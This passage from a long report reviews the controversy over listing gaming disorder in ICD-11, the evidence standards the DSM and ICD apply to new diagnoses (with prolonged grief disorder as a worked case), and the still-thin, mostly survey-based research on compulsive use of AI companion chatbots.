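On November 9, 2016, 26 scholars wrote to WHO's advisory group on mental health, asking it to withdraw the proposal. The letter appeared in print as *Scholars’ open debate paper on the World Health Organization ICD-11 Gaming Disorder proposal* (2017), by Aarseth, Bean and colleagues. The scholars accepted that some gamers have serious problems as a result of playing, but doubted that these problems amounted to a new disorder.

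They argued that the evidence was weak because studies were poor, patients were scarce, researchers disagreed about the symptoms, and the criteria borrowed too much from those for drug and gambling addiction. They also expected a listing to feed a moral panic, stigmatize millions of healthy children, and give authoritarian parents and governments a medical reason to restrict play. They thought it would harm research too, because scientists would try to confirm the official disorder and stop asking what it was.

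The journal published ten commentaries on the letter, most of them in favor of the listing. One, *Balancing between prejudice and fact for gaming disorder* (2017), compared the reluctance to recognize gaming's addictive potential to the earlier view of alcoholism as a personality problem. Van Rooij and 36 co-authors replied to the commentaries in early 2018 and criticized the research in more detail.

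At least 19 publications used a single set of data from Singapore schoolchildren, which made the literature on gaming disorder look larger than it was. Only three of the dozens of papers on the disorder openly shared their data and materials. Most studies surveyed largely healthy people at one point in time. Hardly any registered their analysis plans in advance, so readers could not tell whether the researchers had chosen their hypotheses after seeing the results.

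Van Rooij and colleagues also asked why WHO had singled out games. A quick search of a psychology database had found 229 articles on food addiction, 149 on video game addiction and 117 on sex addiction, yet of these three WHO had proposed only gaming. They rejected the claim that patients need a diagnosis to get help. They pointed out that people see family therapists without having a "family disorder", and that some services for the bereaved and for victims of sexual assault do not require any particular diagnosis.

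More than 50 researchers and clinicians, including Rumpf and Achab, answered the critics in *Including gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (2018). They argued that the critics had ignored the clinical and public health reasons for listing the disorder, and that a listing would make it easier to treat and prevent. They also warned of bias, writing that the games industry would like to be told that gaming disorder is not a public health problem, and that scholars in media psychology and game research may supply it with arguments.

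That warning does little to answer the objections. Aarseth and colleagues had stated that they received no money from any media industry, and using one data set 19 times is a problem regardless of who points it out. The argument from clinical need is better. Henrietta Bowden-Jones, who was about to open Britain's first National Health Service clinic for such problems, told the Royal College of Psychiatrists that she had met a young person that morning who had dropped out of school, had done nothing but play games for months and met every criterion. The mother was desperate for a diagnosis. But the young person's need for help does not settle whether gaming caused the trouble, which was the point van Rooij and colleagues pressed hardest.

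Professional bodies mostly sided with WHO. According to *Sharpening the focus on gaming disorder*, the addiction division of the American Psychological Association and members of the Royal College of Psychiatrists welcomed the listing.

The American video game trade body, the Entertainment Software Association, went further than the scholars. In 2019 it declared that common sense and objective research "prove video games are not addictive" and urged WHO to reverse course. European game developers raised similar concerns. WHO made no visible changes in response. It had released the ICD-11 with gaming disorder in June 2018, and the world's health ministers approved it 11 months later.

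### Which objections have been answered

WHO's definition largely addressed the worry that doctors would diagnose enthusiasts. In 2021 Jesús Castro-Calvo and colleagues published a Delphi study, in which experts rate statements separately, see how the others rated them, and rate them again until they agree or clearly will not. The panel judged how well each criterion in the two manuals separates disordered from ordinary gaming and predicts the course of the problem. According to GCP.Network's summary of expert opinion, tolerance, deception and mood regulation should not be used to diagnose gaming disorder. Healthy but keen players tend to meet these DSM criteria.

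The Delphi panel endorsed all of the ICD-11's features except loss of interest in other activities. According to Musetti and colleagues, the experts could not agree that this was a valid sign of disorder, probably because people's interests vary so much anyway. It is also the hardest feature to judge in users of AI companions.

A study by Adamkovic and colleagues mapped which symptoms tend to occur together in 2,846 young adult gamers and 746 esports players. Loss of control and continued play despite problems were at the center of most of the maps. That supports the ICD-11's choice of features, though a survey of players cannot show that those features constitute a disorder.

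The objection about borrowed criteria still stands. In a recent review, Floros and Mylona found that the ICD-11 had applied all its gambling criteria to gaming without clear justification or earlier supporting research. The two entries are practically identical, and the main difference is that gamblers stake money.

Researchers also still disagree about whether disordered gaming is a condition of its own or a way of coping with another one. Ferguson and colleagues studied 3,034 adolescents in Singapore and concluded that their gaming problems were better understood as a result of other disorders, above all mood disorders and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. *Scientific evidence supports the inclusion of Gaming Disorder in ICD-11*, a statement from the German professional association Fachverband Medienabhängigkeit, reaches the opposite conclusion, based on studies that followed gamers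 over time and studies of people seeking treatment. Bowden-Jones has seen both kinds of patient. Some used games to escape family breakdown or mental illness, while others were high achievers who had switched their drive from schoolwork and sport to gaming.

Brain studies have not settled this either. Gaming cues activate part of the parietal lobe in people with the disorder but not in others, even after long play. One altered brain connection linked to craving returned to normal after successful treatment. These results make it more plausible that disordered gaming resembles other addictions, but they cannot show whether a teenager with both depression and disordered gaming was depressed first.

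Gaming disorder may also be less stable than its listing in a manual suggests. Hong and colleagues found that the diagnosis had changed a year later for 60% of the people they diagnosed, although the number of cases stayed about the same. Loss of interest and loss of control were the least stable criteria. The researchers thought this was partly because many of their cases were mild.

No other behavior has gained its own listing since, though Aarseth and colleagues had warned that recognizing gaming would lead to diagnoses for dancing, exercise and gardening. The critics' prediction that a diagnosis would stigmatize healthy teenagers is harder to check. Bowden-Jones said a diagnosis had helped gambling patients, who learned that they were ill and not wicked, but that tells us little about teenagers who aren't ill.

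### How common is gaming disorder?

The DSM work group wanted reliable prevalence figures before a full listing, and a decade of surveys has not produced them. Griffiths and Pontes list results from 0.7% in Norway to 9.3% in Lithuania, even among large-sample studies they considered robust. *Conceptualization and Measurement of Withdrawal Symptoms in Gaming Disorder* gives a range of 3% to 17%, depending on the region.

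Some of the variation in rates may be real. National surveys have found rates of 10% to 15% among young people in several Asian countries, compared with 1% to 10% in some Western ones. Saunders and colleagues thought critics of the listing had overlooked this. But surveys in different countries often used different questionnaires, which may explain part of the gap.

The choice of sample also has a large effect on prevalence estimates. Many researchers recruited people on gaming forums, where heavy players are easy to find. According to *Gaming Disorders*, a meta-analysis estimated worldwide prevalence at 3.05%, but counting only the studies with stricter sampling lowered the estimate by about a third, to 1.96%.

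When a disorder is rare, a few joke answers can also distort a survey's result. If 10 of every 1,000 teenagers have the disorder and another 20 tick every box as a joke, the survey will report 3% instead of 1%. Przybylski, one of the scholars who wrote to WHO in 2016, has shown that joke and extreme answers inflate estimates of disordered gaming.

Finally, some keen players show many of the signs even though their lives are going well. Studies estimate that they make up 1.1% to 10.9% of gamers. If a questionnaire counts them as cases, they can easily outnumber the people who are unwell. Bowden-Jones guessed that, with proper screening tools, the true rate of the disorder would be under 1% of the population.

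### What countries have done with the listing

The ICD-11 took effect in January 2022, but each country has to bring gaming disorder into its own health system. Training staff to recognize it is a key challenge, according to *Public health approaches and policy changes after the inclusion of gaming disorder*, which collected views on how prepared different countries were.

The United States has moved least. Inter Press Service's *Gaming Disorder* (2018) predicted that American insurance coverage would probably be limited because the country's psychiatrists had not accepted the diagnosis. As of December 2026, the DSM still lists internet gaming disorder in Section III, and Griffiths and Pontes think it will stay there until researchers start using the same measures.

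South Korea has had the most public dispute. It keeps its own classification of diseases, which draws on the ICD but does not adopt its changes automatically. After the 2019 vote, the health ministry favored adding gaming disorder, while the culture ministry, which promotes the country's large games industry, objected. The government set up a joint body of officials and outside experts that year, but it had still not reached a decision by 2025. The country has been slow to adopt the diagnosis even though it built 140 counseling centers and shut off children's games at midnight. Opposition to the diagnosis did not change the outcome at WHO, but it has had much more influence in South Korea, where games are a major export.

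Services can start before either step. In Britain, Bowden-Jones's clinic was preparing to see gamers in the autumn of 2018, more than three years before the ICD-11 took effect.

### How long it took

The table gives the recognition lag for gaming from five possible starting events.

| Starting event | Years to the provisional DSM listing (2013) | Years to the ICD-11's release (2018) | Years to entry into force (2022) |
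|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders released (1978) | 35 | 40 | 44 |
| First case reports (about 1982) | 31 | 36 | 40 |
| Young's papers on internet addiction (1998) | 15 | 20 | 24 |
| World of Warcraft released (2004) | 9 | 14 | 18 |
| WHO's expert meetings begin (2014) | none | 4 | 8 |

Gaming gained a full listing 36 years after its first clinical description, a little over half the 66 years that gambling took. The 36-year figure probably makes the process look slower than it was, because the three men at Duke were playing a coin-operated machine, while the patients whose cases persuaded WHO were mostly playing online games that did not exist until the late 1990s or later. The best known of those games came out in 2004, 14 years before the listing.

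The publishing schedule explains some of the rest. WHO approved the previous revision of the ICD in 1990, when the literature on gaming consisted of case reports, anecdotes and one study of people who said they were hooked, and the next revision came out 28 years later. The American Psychiatric Association published a new edition in 1994, when British researchers were just starting to survey schoolchildren, and nothing comparable until 2013, by which time there was enough research to debate.

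WHO consulted on gaming for about four years. Another three and a half years passed between the ICD-11's release and the date it took effect, a delay that did not depend on new evidence about gaming.

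## What evidence do the manuals demand before they admit a new disorder?

Gambling and gaming disorders could each be added only in a new edition of a manual, but a disorder can now be added between editions. The American Psychiatric Association accepts proposals for the DSM at any time, and WHO updates the ICD-11 between revisions. The main obstacle now is evidence, and the two organizations' requirements differ slightly.

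### How a proposal gets into the DSM

Anyone can propose a change to the DSM online, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *Submit Proposals for Making Changes to DSM-5-TR* (the DSM-5-TR is the text revision of 2022). A proposal for a new diagnosis goes through six steps:

1. The proposer fills in a web form, giving reasons for the change, data on validity, reliability and usefulness to clinicians, and an account of any harm it might do.
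2. The Steering Committee, a group of experts in research, practice and classification, decides whether there is enough evidence to review.
3. One of five Review Committees examines the proposal in detail. Compulsive companion use would probably go to the committee that covers both substance use and impulse control.
4. If the evidence holds up, the association posts the proposal for public comment for at least 30 days.
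5. The Assembly, which represents the association's members, votes on it.
6. The Board of Trustees takes the final vote, and the diagnosis goes into the online edition and later into print.

The American Psychiatric Association set a fairly high threshold for substantial changes, according to Psychiatric News' *Process for Updating DSM-5 is Up and Running* (2017). Paul Appelbaum, who chaired the Steering Committee, said clinicians need time to get used to a set of criteria and researchers rely on the criteria to recruit patients for trials. Proposers had to bring evidence that did not exist when the fifth edition was written. A proposal on AI companions would easily meet that condition, since almost nobody used them in 2013. Appelbaum did not think any algorithm could determine how much evidence is enough.

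Hardly anyone used the website at first. After about eight months it had brought in an editorial correction and some codes for substance use disorder in remission. The committee received 29 proposals in the three years from November 2017. According to *Iterative Revision of the DSM* (Appelbaum, Leibenluft and Kendler, 2021), it sent 17 back with requests for more data, and none had returned by the time of the report. One proposal led to a new diagnosis, prolonged grief disorder. Most of the other successful ones changed existing entries, such as the criteria for an eating disorder and the text on schizophrenia.

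### Requirements for a diagnosis, a provisional listing and a non-disorder

The association sorts proposals into seven types. A new diagnosis is Type 2, and it has to meet six requirements:

- It fits the DSM's definition of a mental disorder.
- There is strong evidence that it is valid, meaning that it picks out a real and distinct condition.
- Clinicians can apply it reliably, so that two of them would usually give the same patient the same diagnosis.
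- It has substantial clinical value. For example, it identifies patients who are not getting appropriate care, or helps clinicians use the treatments they have.
- It does not overlap too much with existing diagnoses.
- Its benefits outweigh its harms, which include diagnosing healthy people and causing patients social or legal trouble.

The untested gambling criteria of 1980 would have failed at least two of these.

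A provisional listing in Section III (Type 6) needs much less evidence. Experts agree on a set of criteria, using any available data, so that researchers can study the same condition. Internet gaming disorder was listed this way while researchers still disagreed about its core signs.

Type 7 is for problems that are not disorders. The DSM lists these in a chapter called "Other Conditions That May Be a Focus of Clinical Attention", which includes relationship problems and bereavement. Proposers have to show that clinicians need to record the problem, but not that something has gone wrong in the patient's mind. When the Steering Committee considered a new diagnosis of suicidal behavior, it agreed that clinicians would benefit from being able to document it. But suicidal behavior occurs with many diagnoses and sometimes with none, so the committee gave it a code in this chapter, along with one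 for nonsuicidal self-injury.

Compulsive companion use could end up in the same chapter if it mostly accompanies other conditions. Owen, the student who keeps reopening his account, would then have an entry in his record describing his problem, but no diagnosis of it.

### The eleven kinds of validator

The requirement for "strong evidence of validity" is the hardest to define. The association's guide for proposers lists eleven kinds of evidence, called validators, and marks six as high priority. It adapted the list from one by the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler, a vice chair of the Steering Committee. The list appears in *The DSM validation method and its decision points*, which analyzes the philosophy behind it.

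| When the evidence applies | Validator | High priority? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the disorder | Family aggregation (the disorder runs in families) | Yes |
| | Social, demographic and cultural factors | No |
| | Environmental risk factors | No |
| | Earlier psychiatric history | No |
| During the disorder | Thinking, emotion, temperament and personality | No |
| | Biological markers | Yes |
| | Other disorders that occur alongside it | No |
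| | Degree or nature of functional impairment | Yes |
| After diagnosis | Diagnostic stability (patients keep the same diagnosis) | Yes |
| | Course of the illness | Yes |
| | Response to treatment | Yes |

The association does not explain how it chose the six. Some choices are easy to defend, since knowing how an illness develops and what relieves it is much of what a clinician wants from a diagnosis. Others depend on what one thinks a mental disorder is. For instance, putting biological markers above personality favors the view that disorders are brain diseases.

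The ranking of validators strongly affects how long a new disorder takes to be recognized. A researcher with one online questionnaire can collect data on all five lower-priority validators in a few weeks. Of the high-priority ones, only impairment is that easy to ask about, and self-reports are a weak measure of it. To study diagnostic stability, course and treatment response, researchers have to diagnose people properly and then see them again months or years later. Most research on AI companions so far consists of surveys.

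It is hard to test whether a disorder runs in families when it involves a new technology. The parents of today's teenage users had no chatbots when they were young, so researchers can't see whether they had the same problem. The best substitute would be to look for related conditions in the family, such as gambling disorder, as twin researchers did when they compared the genetic risks of gambling and alcohol dependence.

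Gaming disorder has a full listing, but its diagnostic stability was poor when Hong and colleagues followed their cases for a year.

### Prolonged grief disorder, from proposal to listing

Prolonged grief disorder was the first new diagnosis to come through the website. An adult qualifies if someone close to them died at least a year ago and they still yearn for that person, or are preoccupied with them, nearly every day. They must also have at least three of eight other symptoms, such as emotional numbness or a feeling that life is meaningless. The grief must cause significant distress or impairment and clearly exceed what their culture or religion expects.

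The research started in the early 1990s, when a group that included Holly Prigerson showed that disordered grief overlaps with depression and anxiety but is distinct from both. Treating bereaved patients for depression relieved the depression but not the grief, so Katherine Shear joined the effort to develop a therapy for grief itself. Prigerson and Shear came to define the condition differently, and in 2013 the DSM's editors merged their criteria and listed the condition provisionally.

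One of the research groups proposed a full listing in 2018. The Review Committee wanted more data and input from the rival group and from experts on grieving children. In June 2019 the association paid for a one-day workshop in New York, where the groups agreed on criteria and on a way to test them using data they already had. Appelbaum and his co-authors believe nothing like it had happened before in the DSM's history.

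The DSM Steering Committee approved the criteria for prolonged grief disorder in January 2020, posted them for comment that spring and approved the final version in August, according to Psychiatric News' *Board Approves New Prolonged Grief Disorder for DSM*. The Assembly normally votes before the Board, but the Board voted first, in October, because the 2022 text revision was close to going to press. The Assembly approved the diagnosis in November, according to Psychiatric News' *Assembly Approves New Diagnosis of Prolonged Grief Disorder for DSM-5-TR*. Approval had taken more than two and a half years, and the revised manual came out 16 months later.

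Kendler's case to the Board for prolonged grief disorder closely followed the six requirements. He said there was substantial evidence that the condition was a mental disorder, strong evidence that it was valid, and good reason to think clinicians could diagnose it reliably. He also said the diagnosis would identify patients who were not receiving appropriate attention, and that its symptoms differed from those of major depression. Researchers had also developed and tested treatments for it. In a randomized trial, a therapy aimed at grief reduced prolonged grief symptoms more than a therapy aimed at depression did. This difference in treatment response counts as evidence on one of the high-priority validators.

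Few proposals will have this much evidence behind them. By the time of the proposal, two research teams had studied the condition for about 25 years and had a treatment that worked, and the condition had spent five years in Section III.

### Was the evidence for prolonged grief good enough?

Eisma (2023) pointed out in *Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR* that researchers had changed the symptoms, time limit and scoring rules for prolonged grief disorder from one proposal to the next. Much of the supporting research therefore concerned earlier versions of the disorder, and it isn't clear how far the findings apply to the final one. Appelbaum and his co-authors concede that studies of proposed disorders often use slightly different criteria, so there may be little direct evidence that clinicians can apply the final set reliably.

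Eisma's more serious objection was that nobody had shown how disordered grief differs from normal grief. Some statistical studies suggest that they differ only in degree. After unnatural deaths, such as accidents or killings, an estimated 49% of bereaved people have pathological grief, and Eisma asked how a reaction that common can be a disorder.

The psychiatrist Awais Aftab found the same gap in the committee's work. Aftab's *A History of Prolonged Grief Disorder's Inclusion in the DSM* discusses a 2023 account of the process by Kendler and two colleagues. That account covers at length which combination of symptoms works best as a threshold, but has almost nothing about why prolonged grief is a disorder. The DSM defines a mental disorder as reflecting a "dysfunction", but does not define the term. Aftab does think the condition is real and disabling, and was impressed by how much research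 supported it.

Estimates of how many people would qualify also vary widely. Prigerson put it at about 4% of the bereaved. Thieleman, Cacciatore and Frances later surveyed 1,137 bereaved people with a standard questionnaire, and 34% met the criteria. Aftab acknowledges that a questionnaire is not a clinical diagnosis, but clinicians and researchers often use questionnaires to find cases. Surveys of gaming disorder had the same problem.

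Even the one-year rule is disputed. Both research teams thought they could identify the disorder six months after a death. Prigerson told the New York Times, in a report also carried by The Japan Times (2022), that the association "begged and pleaded" for a one-year rule to avoid a public backlash. In the published history, the reason is instead that clinicians had not favored a six-month limit. Both may be true, but either way research alone did not set the number. A time limit for compulsive companion use would probably also depend on both data and caution about public opinion.

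### How WHO changes the ICD-11

WHO also takes online proposals from anyone who opens an account on its maintenance platform. According to the Canadian Institute for Health Information's *ICD-11 change request form*, there are five proposal templates, and a detailed justification improves a proposal's chances.

WHO can refer a proposal to its Medical and Scientific Advisory Committee, which has 22 members from different regions and clinical fields and meets online every month. According to *Revision process for the International statistical classification of diseases*, one member reviews the proposal, checks who is behind it and whether they have an interest in the outcome, and recommends accepting it, rejecting it or sending it back with comments. The committee then votes.

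WHO makes minor changes to ICD-11 every year, but it adds new code categories only about every five years because they disrupt health statistics, according to a presentation for NCVHS (2023), a committee that advises the US government on health data. A new disorder that just missed one of these larger updates could wait nearly five years for the next. There are no plans for an ICD-12, so these updates are currently the only way to add a disorder to the ICD.

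The ICD's system handles far more proposals than the DSM's. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's *Health Classifications Update #7* (2025) reports more than 380 in a year. But the ICD covers all of medicine, and the scientific committee made recommendations on only 56 proposals in 2023, double its previous rate.

WHO's standard for evidence is also looser than the DSM's, because it puts a lot of weight on whether a category is useful to clinicians in different countries. *Prolonged grief disorder for ICD-11*, subtitled "the primacy of clinical utility and international applicability", defends the grief diagnosis mainly on these grounds.

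WHO included prolonged grief in the ICD-11, released in 2018, two years before the American Psychiatric Association voted to add it to the DSM. The ICD-11 allows a diagnosis after six months. Its criteria are vaguer than the DSM's and do not state how many of the accompanying symptoms a patient needs. Eisma notes that some of those symptoms are listed as single words, such as "blame", which researchers can interpret in different ways.

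Prolonged grief disorder and gaming disorder both entered the ICD-11 through its full revision, so neither had to pass the update process that a proposal on AI companions would face.

### The residual code

Clinicians can use the ICD-11's residual code, 6C5Y, for a behavior that has no listing of its own. The manual does not specify which behaviors belong there or what criteria they must meet, so in principle a clinician could use the code for a compulsive hobby such as gardening.

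Brand, Rumpf and colleagues (2020), in *Which conditions should be considered as disorders*, suggested how to limit it. They would first apply the ICD-11's requirements for gaming disorder to the new behavior. They then proposed three tests for the research on it:

- **Clinical relevance.** Several studies, including some of people seeking treatment, must show that the behavior itself causes harm and impairment. Another disorder, such as a manic episode, must not explain the problem better.
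- **Theoretical fit.** Theories of addiction must explain the behavior better than the alternatives. If they don't, it may be an impulse-control or obsessive-compulsive disorder.
- **Evidence of mechanism.** Studies using different methods must find the same processes as in other addictions, such as craving set off by reminders. Brain and genetic research counts if there is any. A few papers that try out a new questionnaire are not enough.

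These tests are the authors' proposal, not WHO rules, so clinicians don't have to follow them. Several of the 15 authors had served on expert or advisory groups for WHO or other networks, which may give the proposal some influence. The authors expect individual countries to decide how to use the code.

They applied the tests to three behaviors. Pornography use passed all three tests. Studies had found damage to work and relationships, and brain scans had shown stronger activity in reward areas when people with the problem saw pornographic cues. They would reserve the code for people whose only problem is pornography, because the ICD-11 already lists compulsive sexual behavior disorder under impulse control disorders.

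Compulsive shopping also met the criteria. There was good evidence that it led to debt and damaged relationships, and experiments had examined craving and self-control, but there was only one brain-imaging study. The authors thought compulsive shopping could be diagnosed under the residual code until a later revision, which might give it its own entry.

The evidence for problematic use of social networks was weaker. Most studies had recruited whoever was easy to reach and inferred harm from a high questionnaire score. Some brain studies found parallels with addiction, while others found that the frontal lobes, which are important for self-control, were working normally. The paper called for more studies of patients to settle whether the category was valid. But it suggested that a clinician could still use the code for an individual whose uncontrolled use of social networks was the main cause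 of their suffering and impairment.

By the same reasoning, Owen's clinician could use the code based on Owen's history, long before researchers agree about companion users in general.

The weakest of the tests is theoretical fit. Brand and colleagues say shopping meets it, citing articles that use concepts from addiction research. But researchers' choice of an addiction theory doesn't show that it explains shopping better than a theory of impulse control would. Most studies of chatbot "addiction" start from a general model of addiction, so compulsive companion use could pass this test just because researchers have approached it that way. The test of clinical relevance is much harder to pass by accident, since it requires evidence from patients.

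### The 2026 roadmap for the DSM

On January 28, 2026, the American Psychiatric Association published five papers on the future of the manual (*APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM*, 2026). They come from a committee that the association's Board set up in 2024 under the psychiatrist Maria Oquendo. The committee wants to rename the book the Diagnostic and Scientific Manual and turn it into an online "living document". Oquendo and colleagues expect updates "likely on an annual basis" (*Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM*, 2026).

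Part of this is already in place, since the association has been taking proposals continuously for nearly a decade. The committee also plans regular rounds in which it would ask for improvements. That would be a useful change, because at present the Steering Committee mostly waits for researchers to come forward. Appelbaum and his co-authors doubted in 2021 that this would be enough and thought the committee might need the resources to survey research and write proposals itself.

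Under the roadmap, which Aftab describes in Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026), clinicians would also record the patient's circumstances and daily functioning, any biological findings, and symptoms that occur across disorders, such as anxiety, alongside the diagnosis. When there is too little information for a specific diagnosis, the clinician could give a broad one, such as "psychosis". If the editors made addiction one of these broad categories, someone like Owen might get a diagnosis without a new listing, depending on how they defined the category.

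None of this changes the six requirements for a new disorder. More attention to biology could make the evidence harder to assemble, but the committee accepts that no biological marker is good enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis, with the recent exception of Alzheimer's disease. Oquendo and colleagues also worry about the consequences of finding a disorder's biological cause. After scientists found the genetic cause of Rett syndrome, the DSM's editors removed it from the manual, and some American insurers stopped paying to treat its psychiatric symptoms.

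Some critics wanted the committee to be more demanding. *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (2026), in Psychiatric Times, criticizes the committee for largely ignoring whether the existing diagnoses are valid. Aftab wants the manual to show how good the evidence for each diagnosis is, because a weakly supported disorder now looks just as official as schizophrenia. If the editors did that, they might feel freer to admit a new disorder on modest evidence, since readers could see how modest it was. The change could also expose weak evidence for some disorders already in the manual.

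The new manual has no release date. The association is still collecting opinions from clinicians and the public, including people with mental illnesses, according to Michigan Public (2026). Jonathan Alpert, the committee's vice chair, told Psychiatric Times (2026) in June that work on the next DSM would include adding new disorders and refining existing ones.

Annual updates would save some time at the end of the process. For prolonged grief disorder, 16 months passed between the final vote and the published manual, and annual updates might have cut that by several months. The review before the vote took more than two and a half years, and the research behind the proposal took about 25 years.

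## What does the evidence on compulsive companion use show so far?

Hundreds of people have written online that they cannot stop talking to a chatbot and that it is hurting their sleep, grades or friendships. Thousands more have filled in questionnaires about it. But there is very little research on patients. Published case reports are rare, and there is no tested treatment. Most of the research dates from 2023 or later, so it is much younger than the research on prolonged grief disorder was when that disorder was recognized.

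### A young field with few studies of companions

For *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) searched two large databases in July 2025 and found 37 studies of problematic AI use with original data. Three were from 2023, 13 from 2024 and 21 from roughly the first half of 2025. By comparison, researchers published about sixty studies of gaming addiction in the whole decade from 2000 to 2010.

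Most of the 37 studies were surveys that questioned people once. Twenty sampled college or university students, and 17 came from China. A one-time survey can show that lonely students score higher on a dependence scale, but not whether the loneliness came first. Results from students under heavy academic pressure also may not apply to other users, such as a retired man who uses Replika.

Researchers use "dependence", "addiction", "reliance" and "compulsive use" almost interchangeably. Dagnino and colleagues quote two papers from 2025 that contradict each other. One claims that AI dependency "is now being recognized" as a behavioral addiction, though no diagnostic manual recognizes it. The other argues that dependence is generally milder than addiction.

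Because the labels were unreliable, Dagnino and colleagues read the questions used in each study. Thirteen studies measured addiction-like behavior, six measured reliance on AI for thinking or study, and only three measured emotional attachment to a chatbot. Most of the others mixed these or gave too little detail to classify. Five studies were designed to examine emotional dependence but used questionnaires about addiction. The 37 studies therefore provide much less evidence about companions than their number suggests.

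### Companion use and reliance for study

A student who can no longer write an essay without ChatGPT has a real problem, but it differs from that of Owen, who cannot stop talking to his AI girlfriend. The student has lost a skill, or never learned it, but still controls when to stop and may close the laptop every evening without difficulty.

Much of the research on "AI dependence" is about students who use AI for schoolwork. For example, *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* (2026) defines dependence as excessive reliance on AI for cognitive tasks and measures it by asking students about their academic work. *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI* (2026) reports that medical students who depended more on generative AI also had more stress, anxiety and depression. The correlations were between 0.28 and 0.34, where 0 means no relationship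 and 1 a perfect one. Neither study provides much evidence about people who use a chatbot for company.

Some evidence links using AI for companionship or emotional support, but not for learning, to poorer mental health. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 review, depression among Chinese college students was associated with using conversational AI for companionship but not for learning. In another study in that review, young adults who used generative AI for emotional support had more depression and anxiety, while those who used it to learn and explore had less. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, cites a survey of 364 users in which emotional attachment to a chatbot was associated with higher technology addiction scores, but attachment to its usefulness was not.

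Emotional and practical use are hard to separate in practice, because many people use a general assistant such as ChatGPT for both. Dagnino and colleagues hypothesize that some people start with practical tasks and drift into emotional use without noticing. A high score on a questionnaire about "AI" in general could reflect attachment to a character or just a dislike of writing essays.

### How researchers build the scales

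Vasiliu counted at least seven questionnaires for problematic chatbot use. Researchers made many of them by rewording questionnaires about other things, such as smartphones, social media or the Chinese app WeChat. In one study that covered Replika, seven questions came from a scale for fast-food addiction.

The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which its developers tested on 1,040 Taiwanese adults, follows the DSM's criteria for internet gaming disorder. Those criteria, like the earlier ones for gambling, come from the criteria for drug dependence, which is largely why researchers now ask ChatGPT users about tolerance and withdrawal.

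Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew on users' own experience in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*. They asked 64 Chinese college students to rate how dependent they felt on conversational AI, from 1 to 9, and interviewed the 31 who scored above the average. They then wrote 51 statements under eight headings, based on the interviews and on older scales for internet, smartphone, gaming and social media problems.

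Next, 547 students rated how far they agreed with each statement. Chen and colleagues ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of statements people tend to rate alike, and dropped the statements that fitted no group or more than one. This left 20 statements in four groups: loss of control, withdrawal symptoms, mood modification and negative effects. Of the original eight headings, "virtual intimacy" was the most specific to companions, but it has no group of its own in the final scale.

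Chen and colleagues then tested the scale on 687 more students. Those who scored high also tended to score high on social media addiction, loneliness and insecure attachment. These checks show that the questions fit together and relate to other questionnaires as expected, but they cannot show that a high scorer is ill. Testing that would require clinicians to interview high and low scorers without knowing their scores, then compare the diagnoses with the scores. Vasiliu describes the current evidence as "without clinical correlates".

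Without such interviews, researchers have no sound basis for setting a clinical cut-off, the score above which a person probably has a disorder. Chen and colleagues call the level of dependence among their students "relatively high", but they have no clinical standard to compare it with. More than half the students spent over two hours a day with conversational AI. Their main uses included looking up information, writing, translating and studying, as well as everyday conversation.

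The wording of some scales is another problem. Dagnino and colleagues point to a study whose dependence items included "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information", which users who are simply satisfied might also say. A five-item scale used in several of the 37 studies covers fear of becoming obsolete and the need to maintain an up-to-date image, which sound more like career worries than symptoms of addiction.

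*Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* (2026) followed students through three surveys. Those who scored higher on AI dependence were less likely to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings, the opposite of what one would expect if they were using AI to escape. One explanation the paper gives is that its scale does not measure addiction in the clinical sense and may partly pick out students who are more engaged with their work.

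Research with newer scales has not settled whether men and women differ in compulsive use. Isbulan, Ergene and Demirhan (2026), in *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?*, developed an 18-item scale from the six-component model and gave it to 803 undergraduates. Men and women scored about the same, whereas Chen and colleagues had found that men scored higher on every part of their scale. Daily users scored higher than less frequent users on all four parts, which is unsurprising because one part measures how central AI is to a person's daily routine.

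### Why 24% is not the rate of a disorder

The largest sample in the review by Dagnino and colleagues comes from *AI Technology panic—is AI Dependence Bad for Mental Health?* (2024), in which Huang, Lai and colleagues surveyed Chinese adolescents, with an average age of about 13, twice within a school semester. According to Vasiliu, 17.14% were dependent on AI in the first survey and 24.19% in the second. If the second figure were the rate of a disorder, that disorder would be about eight times as common among these children as gaming disorder is worldwide, using the 3.05% estimate.

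There are several reasons not to read them that way. The questionnaire had only five items, taken from research on smartphone addiction, and the result depends on the cutoff researchers choose for dependence. The rise is also hard to interpret because the number of participants fell from 5,057 in the first survey to 3,843 in the second. Part of the rise may come from differences between the children who dropped out and those who stayed.

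Both surveys took place before September 25, 2023, when the journal received the paper. That was less than ten months after ChatGPT's release, so much of the "AI" that these 13-year-olds had in mind was probably not a companion chatbot.

Even when everyone answers honestly, a fairly accurate questionnaire makes a rare disorder look more common than it is. Suppose that 1% of users have a disorder, and that a questionnaire correctly flags 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Among 1,000 users, it would flag nine of the ten who have the disorder and 99 of the 990 who don't. The measured rate would be 10.8%, although only one in twelve of the people flagged would have the disorder. Nobody knows the error rates of the chatbot scales, because researchers have not checked them against clinical diagnoses.

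A study of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe, which Vasiliu also describes, shows how much the scoring rule affects the share of people counted as addicted. In the study, 32.7% of the students counted as having addictive patterns of use, but 65.8% said they had tried to cut down and failed. Failure to cut down is close to the ICD-11 criterion of impaired control, yet at least half of the students who reported it did not count as addicted. Most of the harms in the study were academic, such as weaker writing skills, so it provides little evidence about companions.

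OpenAI can examine conversations instead of asking people about themselves. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. It was looking for attachment that came at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate amounted to about 1.2 million people.

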